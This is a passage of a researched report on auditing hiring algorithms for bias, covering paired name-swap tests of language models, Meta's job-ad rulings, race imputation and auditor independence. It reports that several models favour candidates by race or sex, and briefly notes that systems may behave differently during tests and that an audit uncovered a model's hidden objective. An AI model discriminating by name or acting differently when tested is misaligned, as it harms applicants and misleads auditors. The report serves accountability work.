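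Only the pairs that got two different answers contribute to the gap. Of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 points, almost the same as the one Kline and his colleagues found among human employers. If names made no difference, the two counts, $b$ and $c$, would be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

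$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White names. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the later models also favoured women.

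| Model | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Male rate minus female rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no significant gap | no significant gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. The evidence for a generational reversal is weak because the study includes only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not test the cause. Their claim that the direction of the bias depends on the model is better supported.

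Differences in opposite directions also cancel out in the average gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. That works out at roughly 2,180 pairs in which it favoured the Black name and 1,460 in which it favoured the White name. Some of these differences may reflect the model's response to a particular name rather than to race. To find out, a tester would also have to swap one White name for another and see how often the answer changed.

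*Before a Human Reads the Name*, published in November 2026, found a bias in the more familiar direction, favouring men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, then estimated a salary for each version. On average, every model gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

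Besides the name, these versions differed in title, pronouns and some stereotyped wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers ran a second experiment on 300 résumés, varying the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. They tested four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. With the wording held constant, the male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the whole gap.

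Legally, a lower estimate for "Mrs." is close to a textbook case of disparate treatment, while a lower estimate for "empathetic" applies to men and women alike and becomes a disparate-impact problem only if women describe themselves that way more often than men do.

Other researchers have found no significant differences. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This result is more reassuring if their test could have detected small gaps. Gao and colleagues needed 24,024 pairs per model to find gaps of less than half a point.

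### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains only part of the disagreement, because the task also matters. DeepSeek models favoured women when deciding on interviews in one study and men when estimating salaries in the other, though the studies may have used different versions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic signals did.

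The wording and realism of a prompt can also change a test's result. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is several times larger than the racial gaps Gao and colleagues found with a bare prompt and one-word answers.

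A profile may signal an applicant's group less clearly than the tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a sample of their profiles. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test using "Black" and "White" profiles may therefore compare an applicant whose race is obvious with one whose race is unclear.

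It is risky to infer how a commercial hiring tool behaves from an experiment on the language model inside it. An auditor should test the product the employer uses, with the employer's prompt and settings, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The auditor needs permission to submit invented cases, but not necessarily access to the code.

### What the test detects and what it misses

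The résumé tool in the earlier example, which penalizes employment gaps, would pass a paired test but fail an outcome test. Suppose 10% of the men and 30% of the women have a gap, and the tool rejects everyone with a gap and advances the remaining men and women at the same rate. The women's impact ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, which is below four-fifths. But if a tester changes only the name on a résumé with a gap, the tool rejects both copies. A vendor can guarantee a perfect result on the paired test by deleting names before scoring, but the tool would still penalize gaps.

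A tool can also treat men and women differently while selecting them at equal rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances anyone with at least 70 points but takes five points off every résumé with a woman's name. The women are better qualified on average, so 50 of them would have reached 70 without the penalty, compared with 40 of the men. With the penalty, only 40 women reach it. The selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1, but ten women have lost an interview because of their names. A paired test would reveal the deduction.

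A paired test can also detect differences that are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. A gap of 2.12 percentage points brings the impact ratio below 0.8 only if the tool advances fewer than about 11% of the White candidates. At higher rates, GPT-3.5-turbo would pass, although the law on disparate treatment makes no such allowance for small differences.

An auditor could try to catch proxies by changing more than the name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes replacing the protected traits and their close proxies in each real applicant's file with those of the better-off group, then scoring the file again. If the decision changes, the auditor sends the file to a human reviewer. The method requires only two runs of the tool per applicant. In a trial on census income data and criminal court records, correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact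 ratio a good deal but left it below four-fifths, because features that the method treated as merit were also correlated with the protected traits.

The test depends partly on judgement, because someone has to decide whether to treat an employment gap as a proxy, which the test changes, or as a qualification, which it holds fixed.

A paired test, like an impact ratio, usually covers a single step of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed candidates to a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

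### Does changing a name change a person's race?

Some critics object that the test rests on a confusion about race. A person's race affects where they grow up, which schools they attend and how other people treat them, and all of this shapes their résumé. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" does not change that history. On this view, it makes little sense to talk of the same person with a different race, so the test cannot measure the effect of race on anyone. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study of résumé screening, partly accepts this objection. It uses racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals and does not assume that they describe a real person's race.

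The reply is that a disparate-treatment claim needs much less. If an employer rejects a résumé because the name suggests a Black applicant, the employer has treated that applicant worse because of race, whatever race ultimately is. The test measures this reaction. The reply seems right, but it means that the test does not measure racial disadvantage as a whole. If discrimination has already affected someone's schooling or work history, both résumés in a paired test include those effects, so comparing how they are treated does not reveal them.

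A stronger, more practical version of the objection is that names also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues acknowledge. If a tool marks down a name because it associates the name with poverty, a tester may mistake class bias for racial bias. Using many names helps only if they don't all have the same associations. Adding other cues, such as membership of a society for Black engineers, makes the racial signal clearer but may also add information relevant to the job.

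### Facebook's job adverts

Job adverts on social media are harder to test because a tester cannot easily duplicate the users being sorted. Facebook's software decides who sees an advert, and someone who never sees it won't know to complain. But an outsider can buy adverts and see who receives them.

Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023) describes how the campaign group tested Facebook's delivery of job adverts. It specified only that the audience should be adults who lived in or had recently been in the country, and chose the option to show each advert to the people most likely to click on it. The adverts were real ones from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral images and wording, according to a lawyer for the Dutch complainants interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Ekklesia, a British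 news site, reported that in the Netherlands women made up 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist, and men 79% of those who saw one for a chef. In France, the audience was 94% female for a childcare job and 85% male for a pilot's job, according to the *Rapport annuel d’activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body.

Meta, which owns Facebook, responded that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That doesn't explain the results, because Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by gender. A better defence would be that men are more interested in some jobs and click on those adverts more often. The test can't rule this out, because it compares different jobs and doesn't measure how many women wanted each one.

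To control for qualifications, a tester can advertise two jobs that require the same qualifications but currently employ different proportions of men and women. Researchers at the University of Southern California did this in 2021 and still found a difference in who saw the adverts, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

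The Dutch and French equality bodies did not require the outsiders to rule out every other explanation. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the test created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta accepted that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The French body reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025.

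Putting the burden on the company makes sense here because only Meta can examine who was online, how its software predicted their clicks and what would happen if it left gender out. The Dutch institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it, so in effect it derived a duty to audit from ordinary equality law.

Neither case shows that such a duty is easy to enforce. France's Défenseur des droits gave Meta three months to ensure that its job adverts did not discriminate, but the body's decisions are not binding. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that the company rejected the finding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order it to act by a deadline and, if that also fails, publish a report naming it.

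The US Justice Department achieved more by suing Meta. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that the 2022 settlement required the company to develop a new delivery system and pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. But the settlement covered only housing adverts for users in the United States.

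## Demographic data and what happens when it is missing

To calculate an impact ratio by race, an auditor has to know each applicant's race, and many organisations have never recorded it, sometimes because the law forbids it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity on applications for credit other than mortgages, while a separate statute requires them to collect it for mortgages. A regulator can therefore compare mortgage refusals by race but has no such records for car loans. Some organisations are allowed to ask but fear that a rejected applicant will accuse them of using the answer. Others ask, but some applicants don't answer. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data left the question about race blank.

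A company that doesn't know anyone's race cannot deliberately use it, but Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that its software can still pick up race from proxies. Checking for this requires demographic data. To measure how much the other columns in a dataset reveal about a protected characteristic, Ceccon and colleagues train a model to predict the characteristic from those columns, and they need people whose characteristic is already known to do so.

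### How much missing data can hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 600 of them state their sex. An auditor who counts only those 600 finds an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. The second row of this table shows what might be true of the other 400:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex known | 150 of 300 (50%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.90 |
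| Sex unknown to the auditor | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 270 of 500 (54%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 0.72 |

The true ratio is then well below four-fifths. An auditor could not detect this from the totals, because the tool selected similar shares of the people whose sex was unknown (45%) and those whose sex was known (47.5%). This could easily happen if, say, the missing answers came mostly from one recruitment website that never asked applicants their sex and advertised different jobs.

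New York City's law lets auditors exclude people of unknown race or sex from the calculation, as long as the audit reports how many were excluded. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the law and found that 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits excluded far more people than they counted. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

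The researchers then calculated how far the missing people could move each published ratio. Let $a_{app}$ be the number of known applicants from a group, $a_{sel}$ the number of them whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants with missing data. If all the missing people belonged to this group, its selection rate $SR_a$ would lie between two extremes, one in which the tool rejected all of them and one in which it selected all of them:

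$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \;\le\; SR_a \;\le\; \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

For the women in the example, the rate could be as low as 135/700 (19%) or as high as 535/700 (76%). Dividing these limits by the 50% rate for known men gives an impact ratio between 0.39 and 1.53.

Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of those they could test had a lower limit below it. The audits therefore don't rule out a low ratio in these cases, but the 70% is not an estimate of how many tools have one. A ratio would be as low as its lower limit only if every missing person belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all, which the researchers agree is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption too, since earlier research suggests that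 people who don't give their demographic data differ from those who do.

Auditors could narrow the range a little by looking at the tool's decisions on the missing people, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report those decisions. In the example, the auditor would know that the tool selected 180 of the 400 missing people, so it cannot have rejected them all. But if the 180 were all men and the 220 it rejected were all women, the ratio would be 0.38, which is slightly below the formula's minimum because the formula holds the men's rate fixed. To learn much more, the auditor has to find out, or guess, which demographic group each missing person belongs to.

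### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The usual way to guess a person's race or ethnicity in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where members of each racial group live. It then estimates the probability that the person belongs to each of six groups, which *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) lists as Hispanic people and five non-Hispanic groups: White, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

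For each group $r$, the analyst looks up two figures: $u_r$, the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and $v_r$, the share of the group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to the group is then

$$p_r = \frac{u_r\,v_r}{\sum_k u_k\,v_k}$$

In words, the analyst multiplies the two figures for each group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one. Here is an invented case, with the smaller groups combined:

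| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members who live in the area, per 100,000 nationwide | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 83% |
| White | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Other | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3% |

The surname alone gives a 50% chance that the person is Black, and the address raises it to 83%. If the same person lived in an area that was home to 2 of every 100,000 Black people and 10 of every 100,000 people from the other groups, the probability would be 17%.

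The analyst can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding gives each person the most likely label, so this applicant would count as Black. Weighting counts the applicant as 0.83 of a Black person and 0.13 of a White one. If $y_i$ is 1 for an applicant whom the tool selected and 0 for anyone else, and $p_{ir}$ is the probability that applicant $i$ belongs to group $r$, the group's estimated selection rate is

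$$\hat{s}_r = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,p_{ir}}{\sum_i p_{ir}}$$

#### Where the guesses go wrong

BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often untrue. Relatives with the same surname may live near each other, and McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tries to correct for this by adding data from voter files on which surnames occur where. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

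Even so, the probabilities are fairly accurate for large populations but much less reliable for individuals. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes the race people report for themselves. Of the voters whom the method labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. The method also labelled 32% of all self-described Black voters as White.

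Mistakes like these usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are really White, the measured selection rate for Black applicants is 39.5%. If a tenth of the people labelled White are really Black, the measured rate for White applicants is 48.6%. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.81, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

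Weighting has a similar problem. Suppose two applicants, one Black and one White, have the same surname and live on the same street, and BISG gives each a 50% chance of being Black. The tool rejects the Black applicant and selects the White one. Weighting credits half of each decision to each group, so both groups appear to have a selection rate of 50% and the estimate shows no disparity. McCartan and colleagues show that weighting understates a racial gap whenever there is also a gap in the same direction among people with the same name and address. In North Carolina, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of White voters, but weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points.

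Guessed race can also overstate a gap. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to car insurance prices and found that monthly premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters. When they used guessed race, the gap rose to $3.42. Mislabelling alone would have cut it to $1.71, but BISG is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums depend on the area. The example is somewhat extreme because the researchers had only average prices by postcode, age and sex, so the outcome was tied more closely to address than a hiring decision would be. However, studies of mortgages have also found overstated gaps. Greenwald and colleagues found that errors in guessed race biased the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%, according to *STRATA* (2025).

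Corrections exist, but they need their own assumptions. McCartan and colleagues propose one that raises the estimate for party registration to 48.5 points, much closer to the truth. It assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people who share a race, a place and whatever else the analyst has recorded. That seems reasonable for party registration but risky for a tool that reads names on résumés, because the tool may be reacting to the name itself, which is what a paired test is meant to detect.

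US regulators have nevertheless relied on guessed race in serious cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, used it in a 2013 action against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether such guesses could support large penalties. Their criticism is fair for borderline results, because a BISG ratio of 0.81 or 0.78 is weak evidence of which side of 0.8 the true ratio is on. A very large gap is harder to attribute to errors in the guesses, and BISG is a sensible way to decide where to investigate further when nobody has better data.

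### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use them only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European employer can test for sex discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an exception to test for discrimination by ethnic origin or disability.

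The AI Act created such an exception in 2024, but only for providers of high-risk systems, "provider" being the Act's term for a vendor or developer. An employer that used a vendor's tool could not rely on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Deployers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and so may providers and deployers of other AI systems. The organisation must have a strict need for the data and meet six conditions:

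- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
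- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition might require an employer to explain why it cannot simply run paired tests on invented résumés. A good answer would be that these tests miss rules such as the penalty for employment gaps.

Article 4a permits testing but does not require it of the newly included organisations. An employer that does not want to know its selection rates by ethnic origin can still decline to collect the data. The duty to look for bias in high-risk systems rests on their providers, who often have no contact with the applicants.

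In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to restrict the exception to what is strictly necessary and to limit its scope clearly, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the strict necessity test. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus*.

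### The privacy objection

The strongest reason not to collect this data is that the organisation might lose control of it. Hackers can steal a file of applicants' ethnic origins and illnesses, a manager can use it to discriminate, and a later government can demand it. Applicants whose ethnicity is leaked cannot change it as they would a stolen password. They can reasonably distrust an employer that asks for such details to prove it does not use them in hiring decisions.

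Guessing race with BISG does not really answer this objection, because the organisation still has a racial label for each person, which the person never supplied and may be unable to correct. A better answer is to keep the demographic data from the people who make decisions.

One way to keep individual applicants' answers from recruiters is to use a trusted third party. Applicants give their ethnicity to an outside body under a code number, the employer sends that body its decisions under the same codes, and the body returns only totals for each group. In Europe, however, the ban on access by "other parties" makes this arrangement legally doubtful if the employer collected the data first. An employer could argue that an auditor who acts only on its instructions is not another party, but such an auditor would be less independent.

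Encryption can remove the need to trust a single body. In one method, secret sharing, an applicant's device splits the applicant's answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. If 1 means "woman", the device might send 73 to one organisation and −72 to another. Each organisation adds up its numbers for the applicants the tool selected, and the sum of the two totals is the number of women selected. Neither organisation learns any individual's answer unless the two collude. But totals can still reveal the answer of someone in a very small group, and encryption doesn't help when people decline to answer.

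Voluntary surveys collect people's own descriptions of themselves, which are better evidence than surnames. However, some people do not reply, and those who most expect discrimination may be the least willing to. Asking after the decision helps, because the answer can no longer affect it.

An auditor doesn't need an answer from everyone, though. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example picked 100 of the 400 missing people at random, persuaded them all to state their sex, and found that the tool had selected 15 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men. Multiplying by four gives 60 of 200 and 120 of 200, which leads to the true ratio of 0.72. Real samples would be less exact, and getting everyone to reply would take effort. But the auditor would learn more from a small random sample with a high response rate than from a large survey that most people ignore, and the organisation would hold sensitive data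 on far fewer people.

### Disability, age and very small groups

Almost all the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined covered only race and sex, which the law requires. The researchers recommend that future laws add disability, pregnancy and age. Age should be the easiest to add, because many employers can work it out from their records. Pregnancy is likely to be harder, because it is temporary and few applicants would mention it.

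Disability is even harder to audit for, because US law generally bars employers from asking about it before they make a job offer, and auditors cannot infer it from surnames. Disabilities also differ, so an average across all disabled applicants could hide harm to some of them. For example, a timed game might reject people who have difficulty using a mouse but have no effect on people who are deaf. A tester can add membership of a disability organisation to one of two identical résumés, but this would not show how the game scores someone with slower reactions. To find that out, the auditor would have to recruit people with particular impairments to play it.

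Audits often leave out small racial groups even when the data is complete. New York's rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compared this threshold with census figures for the city. When they divided residents by both race and sex, eight of the sixteen categories were below 2%, including Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, at 0.02%. The eight categories cover about 346,000 people. Residents of two or more races make up 3.4% of the population, which is above the threshold, but the men and women in this group each fall below it when counted separately.

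Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% rule. Some protection against meaningless numbers is useful, since one more rejection can change a tiny group's ratio completely, but a minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. In an audit of a million applications, a group that makes up 1.9% has 19,000 people, enough for a reliable ratio, yet the auditor may omit it. In an audit of 200 applications, a group that makes up 3% has six people, and the auditor must publish a ratio that is mostly due to chance. Combining several years of data would also help with groups that fall below the minimum.

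Missing data also distorts results most for small groups. Gerchick and colleagues note that for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants, even a few people of unknown race could give the ratio almost any value. In experiments on seven datasets, Ceccon and colleagues found that removing much or even all of a disadvantaged group from the training data led to less discrimination than combining proxies with biased outcome labels. This suggests that adding more members of such groups to the training data, which vendors sometimes hope will help them, may matter less than people assume. The researchers could measure these effects only because they had kept the group in the test data.

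## The auditor's access and independence

Even with complete demographic data, an auditor depends on what the company is willing to show. For example, an auditor can answer different questions about the same tool with the employer's shortlists than with the vendor's internal files.

### What each kind of access can show

For the résumé tool, the main kinds of access would work like this:

| What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
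|---|---|---|
| A published summary | What the company claims, and which figures it chose to publish | Whether the figures are right, and what the company left out |
| The ability to submit queries | Whether changing a name or adding an employment gap changes the score | How many real applicants have such gaps |
| Decision logs with demographic data | Selection rates for men and women in each job | Which features caused a difference, and whether the job justifies using them |
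| Training data | Whether past hiring favoured men, and which groups are scarce in the data | What the finished tool learned from the data |
| The model itself | Which features it uses, and how it would treat any set of applicants | Why the vendor chose this version |
| Staff and internal documents | Why the vendor penalizes gaps, and which alternatives it rejected | Whether the tool works as the documents describe |

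Published summaries are the easiest source for an auditor to get, but they often contain little information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets in which vendors described AI systems they sell to US local governments. Twenty-two received the lowest of three scores for how much information they gave about training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. The vendors filled in the fact sheets voluntarily, and some told the researchers they saw the sheets as a way to attract customers.

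Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor needs at least "black-box" access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Their main reason is that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's choice of design and settings. An auditor who studies only the data may spot a likely problem, but has to test the finished model to see whether the problem arose. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can inspect every component as well.

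Black-box tests don't reveal why developers made their choices. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. This spread more emotional content, and Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Someone who had read the ranking formula earlier might have questioned the weighting.

Cen and Alur see no clear reason why an auditor would need more than black-box access to calculate an impact ratio, provided the auditor knows what the applicants are like. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because invented résumés don't show who actually applies.

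Determining whether a less discriminatory alternative exists requires much more access. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that, under a straightforward reading of US law, the person bringing the claim must produce a model that performs as well as the company's and discriminates less. Developers guard their models, training procedures and data as trade secrets, so an outsider has little to build one from. If the auditor can see the vendor's record of the versions it tried, looking for an alternative there would be easier than building one.

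More detailed outputs can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares audits that stop once the evidence is sufficient. For one model, an auditor needed 2,349 queries on average with only yes-or-no decisions, but 708 with the model's raw scores. However, a gap in raw scores, like a gap in New York's scoring rate, may not match the gap in actual decisions.

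How much an auditor sees today depends largely on who they work for. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything, and competition is making companies more restrictive. Limited access can affect what auditors find. In an experiment cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only submit queries did not. Even the organization deploying a system may lack access to the vendor's files. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want public bodies' contracts with vendors to provide for access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing.

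### How accurate figures can mislead

A company can make its system look fairer than it is without making a false statement, by choosing which data to give the auditor. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply in each half of the year. From January to June the system selects 100 men and 90 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor then retrains it, and from July to December it selects 100 men and 65 women, a ratio of 0.65. If the company supplies only the data from January to June, the auditor will correctly report a ratio of 0.90, but for a version that is no longer in use.

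The choice of period can also help a company whose tool has not changed. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75, and 250 people from each group apply every quarter. The ratio would reach 0.8 by chance in more than a third of quarters. At least one quarter in the year would reach it about 85% of the time, so a company that could pick its quarter would usually pass. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's rules let a company exclude particular periods as long as it discloses the choice.

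A vendor with hundreds of models can also choose which jobs to include in an audit and which cut-off to test. Brookings' early analysis, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, recommends that auditors examine a representative sample of models and generally not assume good faith. It also recommends that companies keep the versions they deployed and the relevant data, so that an auditor can test what applicants actually faced. A system may also behave differently during a test, so a regulator can require logs of real decisions and have the auditor check that the system gives the same answers when tested.

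Regulators can also change what the auditor presumes. If $r$ is the tool's true impact ratio, an auditor who presumes compliance starts from the hypothesis $H_0$ and abandons it only if the data make it implausible:

$$H_0: r \ge 0.8 \qquad\qquad H_1: r < 0.8$$

Cen and Alur note that presuming compliance gives a company a reason to supply as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely rules out compliance. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough data to rule out a ratio below 0.8. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9. With 100 applicants from each group, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.70, so the company would not have proved compliance. To do so at the conventional 5% significance level, it would need about 435 applicants from each group.

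The reversed presumption would be hard on small employers, who may never have that many applicants. It seems better suited to vendors, who can combine several years of data for the same job.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to report bad news to a client. A vendor that selects, pays and can dismiss its auditor can look for a lenient firm or replace one that reports an unwelcome result. This can happen even in a "third-party audit", because the term usually means only that the auditor works outside the vendor and the deployer, and one of them often pays. Cen and Alur use the term more narrowly, for audits by people the company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists.

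Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, consider a paid auditor independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They work for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. Their possible safeguards include a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and letting the government select the auditor. Of these three, only government selection would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

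Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone does not explain why people trust financial audits more. Financial auditors need a licence and follow common standards that limit their choices. Brookings adds that they are liable if they enable fraud knowingly or through negligence, and that a US board oversees the auditors of public companies. Investors also have reason to care about audit quality because they lose money if an audit misses fraud.

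These protections are far from perfect. Ernst & Young missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, and Brookings notes that the US oversight board has made little use of its powers. But AI auditing largely lacks even these protections. Lam and colleagues describe an industry without agreed standards or official certification bodies, although private training programmes have appeared. If an auditor clears a hiring tool and a court later finds the tool discriminated, the auditor shares the liability only if the contract says so, according to Brookings. Job applicants bear the harm but usually can't tell it happened, so they put little pressure on auditors to do better.

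Without common standards, very different exercises can count as audits. Brookings describes an audit of a tool from the vendor HireVue in which the auditor read documents about a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse data or test a model. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release.

### BABL AI's letter on a Harver tool

On 17 July 2025, BABL AI issued an opinion letter on Harver's Soft Skills Platform, which screens applicants with games that pymetrics developed. The letter comes with a summary for clients, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*.

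Harver, not BABL AI, ran the bias test in June 2025 on data from 2024. BABL AI checked the work by reading documents, interviewing staff, watching parts of the analysis and inspecting samples of the data. Harver was responsible for ensuring that its documents contained no misrepresentations. Lam and colleagues call this approach "indirect verification", as opposed to "direct assessment", in which the auditor tests the system.

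Lam and colleagues argue that indirect verification can make auditors more impartial, because auditors do not have to judge the quality of their own tests. The argument has some merit, but indirect verification also leaves the company to design the test. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

In BABL AI's opinion, Harver's testing and results met the criteria in the letter "in all material respects". The criteria cover how Harver measured disparate impact, who at the company is responsible for it, and whether Harver assessed the risks. None of them sets a minimum impact ratio. If a ratio falls below 0.8, the company has to give a justification, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 could in principle pass.

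The lowest published ratio was 0.91, for Asian applicants. But the calculation by race left out 317,513 of the 474,711 applicants (67%) because their race was unknown. The letter gives one pooled figure for each group, with no breakdown by job or employer. The figures also assume that clients use the default cutoff and recommend everyone who scores above the 50th percentile, but clients can change that cutoff.

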